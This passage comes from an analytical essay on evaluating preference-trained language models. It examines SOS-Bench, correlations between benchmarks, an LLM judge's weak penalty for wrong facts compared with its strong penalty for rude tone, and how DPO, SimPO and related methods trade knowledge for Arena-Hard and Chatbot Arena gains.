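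| Instruction following | 740 | IFEval, with instructions that a program can check |
| Safety | 129,090 | refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, avoiding social stereotypes |

They treat the groups as measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the groups match those qualities only loosely. A model that knows more can still lie, as they acknowledge, and following a checkable instruction is a small part of being helpful. The group names can also mislead. "World knowledge" includes math and coding, and one safety test, on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, gives credit for wrong answers, so a model that forgets things would score as safer on it.

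The evidence for the lack of correlation comes from benchmarks other than SOS-Bench. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models' scores on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, with the same models' scores on Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
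| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

With eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, and one of 0.40 has an even wider interval. The data are compatible with both no relationship and a strong one, so the table doesn't justify the words "do not correlate". All eight models are also near the top, and correlations are usually lower among similar models than across a wide range of models.

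Even if the weak correlations are real, they don't show that the win rates are wrong, because people's votes on Chatbot Arena also correlate only moderately with the tests. A model can answer users better than its rival without knowing more, so the judge's preferences may reflect a real quality that the tests don't measure.

Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's technical prompts with questions from general forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This result can be read in the same two ways as the previous one. The judge may reward a manner of answering, whatever the subject, or some models may be better at answering questions of every kind. To show that a win rate is misleading, researchers need to examine the answers and check whether the judge prefers worse ones.

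### A wrong fact in every answer

Feuer and colleagues did this by making four altered sets of their best model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts. The model was a Llama 3 8B trained with DPO. For one set, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. For the other three, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers, with instructions not to change the facts. GPT-4o mini then judged all the sets, and the table shows how much of the original score each one lost.

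| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

If the original win rate were 40%, the wrong facts would have lowered it by about 5 points, which is less than SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO on Mistral 7B Base. So a new method could introduce an important error into every answer and still get a higher win rate than an older method, if its answers improved in other ways that the judge rewards.

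The comparison between the rows is not entirely fair, because some edits changed much more of the answer than others. A wrong fact changes one sentence. In one example, a long guide to building a chatbot tells the reader not to normalize some data when the original said to do so, and the rest of the advice stays correct. For the sarcastic set, GPT-4o mini was told to rewrite the whole answer as rudely as possible and try to annoy the reader. Most people would dislike the result too, and the experiment has no human verdicts to compare with the judge's. The short answers may have lost useful content along with the padding.

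The 13% could also mean either that the judge detected the errors but gave them little weight, or that it missed them. GPT-4o mini is a small model, and even GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to math questions when Zheng and colleagues tested it. A stronger judge would help only if the errors were missed.

The paper's title is also based on another experiment. Feuer and colleagues asked four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. These are the criteria's average correlations with the overall score across the models they tested.

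| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

The evidence that style in general outweighs accuracy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each judge gave all its ratings in one reply, so its overall preference for an answer may have raised every rating. In a separate analysis of 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, ratings for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, as they would if this had happened. In the test with altered answers, repetitive wording lowered scores less than a wrong fact did, even though the instructions defined good style as a varied vocabulary and a friendly tone without formulaic lists. Tone clearly affected the scores, and brevity lowered them a lot, consistent with the length bias that Dubois and colleagues found.

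### Supervised data against preference training

Feuer and colleagues also used SOS-Bench to compare models before and after DPO. They took versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for chat on three different sets of supervised data, then trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback. Each table cell gives the score before and after DPO.

| Supervised data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
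|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

(For UltraChat, another table in the paper gives an Arena-Hard score of 4.4 before DPO and a safety score of 46.8 after it. With those figures the win rate rises by 9.4 points instead of 4.6, and safety falls by 1.1 instead of rising by 0.6.)

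DPO lowered knowledge scores in all three cases. The drops of 1.0 to 1.8 points are small, but with more than 22,000 questions they are at least 2.7 standard errors. Feuer and colleagues conclude that preference training improves safety and instruction following but reduces knowledge. Their data don't support the claim about instruction following, where the largest change is 2.0 points and a test of 740 questions can reliably detect only changes of 5 points or more. Safety improved clearly with Magpie and hardly at all with Tulu.

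They credit most of the progress on SOS-Bench to the supervised stage, and say that the size of the supervised data set predicts the scores better than how the data were selected. The table also shows that the supervised data matter. Before DPO, instruction-following scores range over 7.2 points between data sets, more than three times the largest change from DPO. Size alone can't explain that range, since Magpie, the largest of the three sets with 450,000 examples, has the lowest score. The data sets also differ in who wrote the answers and what they cover.

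Preference training had a much larger effect on the judge's scores. With Magpie, DPO added 22.8 points on Arena-Hard, while the knowledge score fell by 1.8. Someone who read only the Arena-Hard scores would think that this second stage of training had greatly improved the model.

The choice of method shows the trade more directly. Starting from the UltraChat model, Feuer and colleagues compared five preference methods.

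| Method | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

Methods that score higher on Arena-Hard tend to score lower on knowledge and instruction following, with a rank correlation of −0.9 for both. With only five methods, unrelated rankings would show a correlation at least this strong in either direction about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weak. ORPO kept the most knowledge, just as it kept arithmetic in two of the four set-ups of Meng and colleagues, but its safety score fell by 4.8 points. No method in the table improved on the starting model in every column.

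### Eleven places on Chatbot Arena

Meng and colleagues also tested whether their gain carried over to human votes. They had developed their Gemma 2 model using only automatic scores, then submitted it to Chatbot Arena. Their model ranked 25th, and the original Gemma 2 9B ranked 36th. As of September 16, 2024, their model was the highest-ranked one with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

This is better evidence than another automatic benchmark would be, because they hadn't used Arena votes to choose the model. It supports the claim that people also prefer the trained model's answers. The improvement in direct comparisons may be modest, though, because neighboring places on the Arena can have similar ratings. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, 38 rating points covered ten places. If the ratings were as close together here, eleven places would be about 40 points, and the trained model would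 win about 56% of direct comparisons with the original.

The Arena result doesn't settle whether SimPO is better than DPO. Meng and colleagues submitted the SimPO model but report no Arena result for the Gemma model they had trained with DPO. The DPO model trailed the SimPO model by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.2 points on Arena-Hard, and those gaps would probably be hard to detect in Arena votes.

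They also report no Arena result for the published Llama 3 model, which would have been more revealing. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, where most prompts are technical problems, had risen from 22.3% to 36.5% while its arithmetic got worse. Arena voters might have marked it down if they checked the answers, or liked it as much as the judge did if they didn't.
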